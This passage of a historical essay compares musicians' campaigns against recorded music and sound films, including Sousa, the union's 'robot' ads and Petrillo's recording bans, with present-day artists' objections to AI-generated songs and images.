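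Unemployed musicians gained something from the fund, but it was small compared with the work they had lost. Cinema musicians in Washington earned roughly $80 a week in 1931. At that rate, $4 million would have paid for about 960 full-time jobs, around a tenth of those that had disappeared from theatres in two years. The conflict also continued, and the union banned recording again for twelve months in 1948, according to All About Jazz's *How 1948 Changed Everything*.

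### Why the complaints about art faded

Payment is the most likely reason Sousa stopped attacking recorded music. He stopped after composers won royalties, and he continued to judge new technology by whether it paid them.

The union stopped its ads in 1931, before anyone had offered it payment, so payment cannot explain the decision. By then about half of the theatre jobs had gone, and audiences had accepted sound films. Either could have made the ads seem pointless, and the campaign was also expensive. Because all this happened within a few years, it is unclear from the record which mattered most. The settlement of 1944 came too late to explain why the earlier talk of art had faded, because Petrillo was already demanding work for his members by the time he negotiated with the record companies.

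These documents show the motives of leaders who had something to negotiate. A violinist who lost her cinema job might have found recordings soulless for the rest of her life without anyone writing it down. Many listeners took to sound films before the first robot appeared in a newspaper, so most may never have had a strong objection to overcome.

### Differences between records and generated art

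A record still carries a human performance. Defenders of sound films made this argument in 1929, telling Exhibitors Herald-World that a violinist's mood reaches the audience through a loudspeaker too. The union conceded part of the point in an ad, writing that the robot "can make no music of himself". Someone who thinks music needs a human player could come to accept records as a new way of hearing one. That person cannot accept a fully AI-generated song on the same grounds, so the success of records is weak evidence that people will get used to AI music.

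The consent objection was also narrower than it is today. Record companies used Sousa's marches without paying him, but a record of a march could advertise its composer and could not be used to compose new marches. Most cinema musicians lost their jobs to recordings that other people had made, and no machine had been trained on their playing. An illustrator today can suffer both harms, because developers can train an image generator on her pictures without paying her, and she can then lose commissions to it.

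Petrillo's union could also stop the supply of new records by refusing to play, because every new record needed musicians. Illustrators can't stop image generators this way, because those already trained would keep working even if every illustrator stopped drawing. Today's licences for music generators came from lawsuits by record labels, not a strike by musicians.
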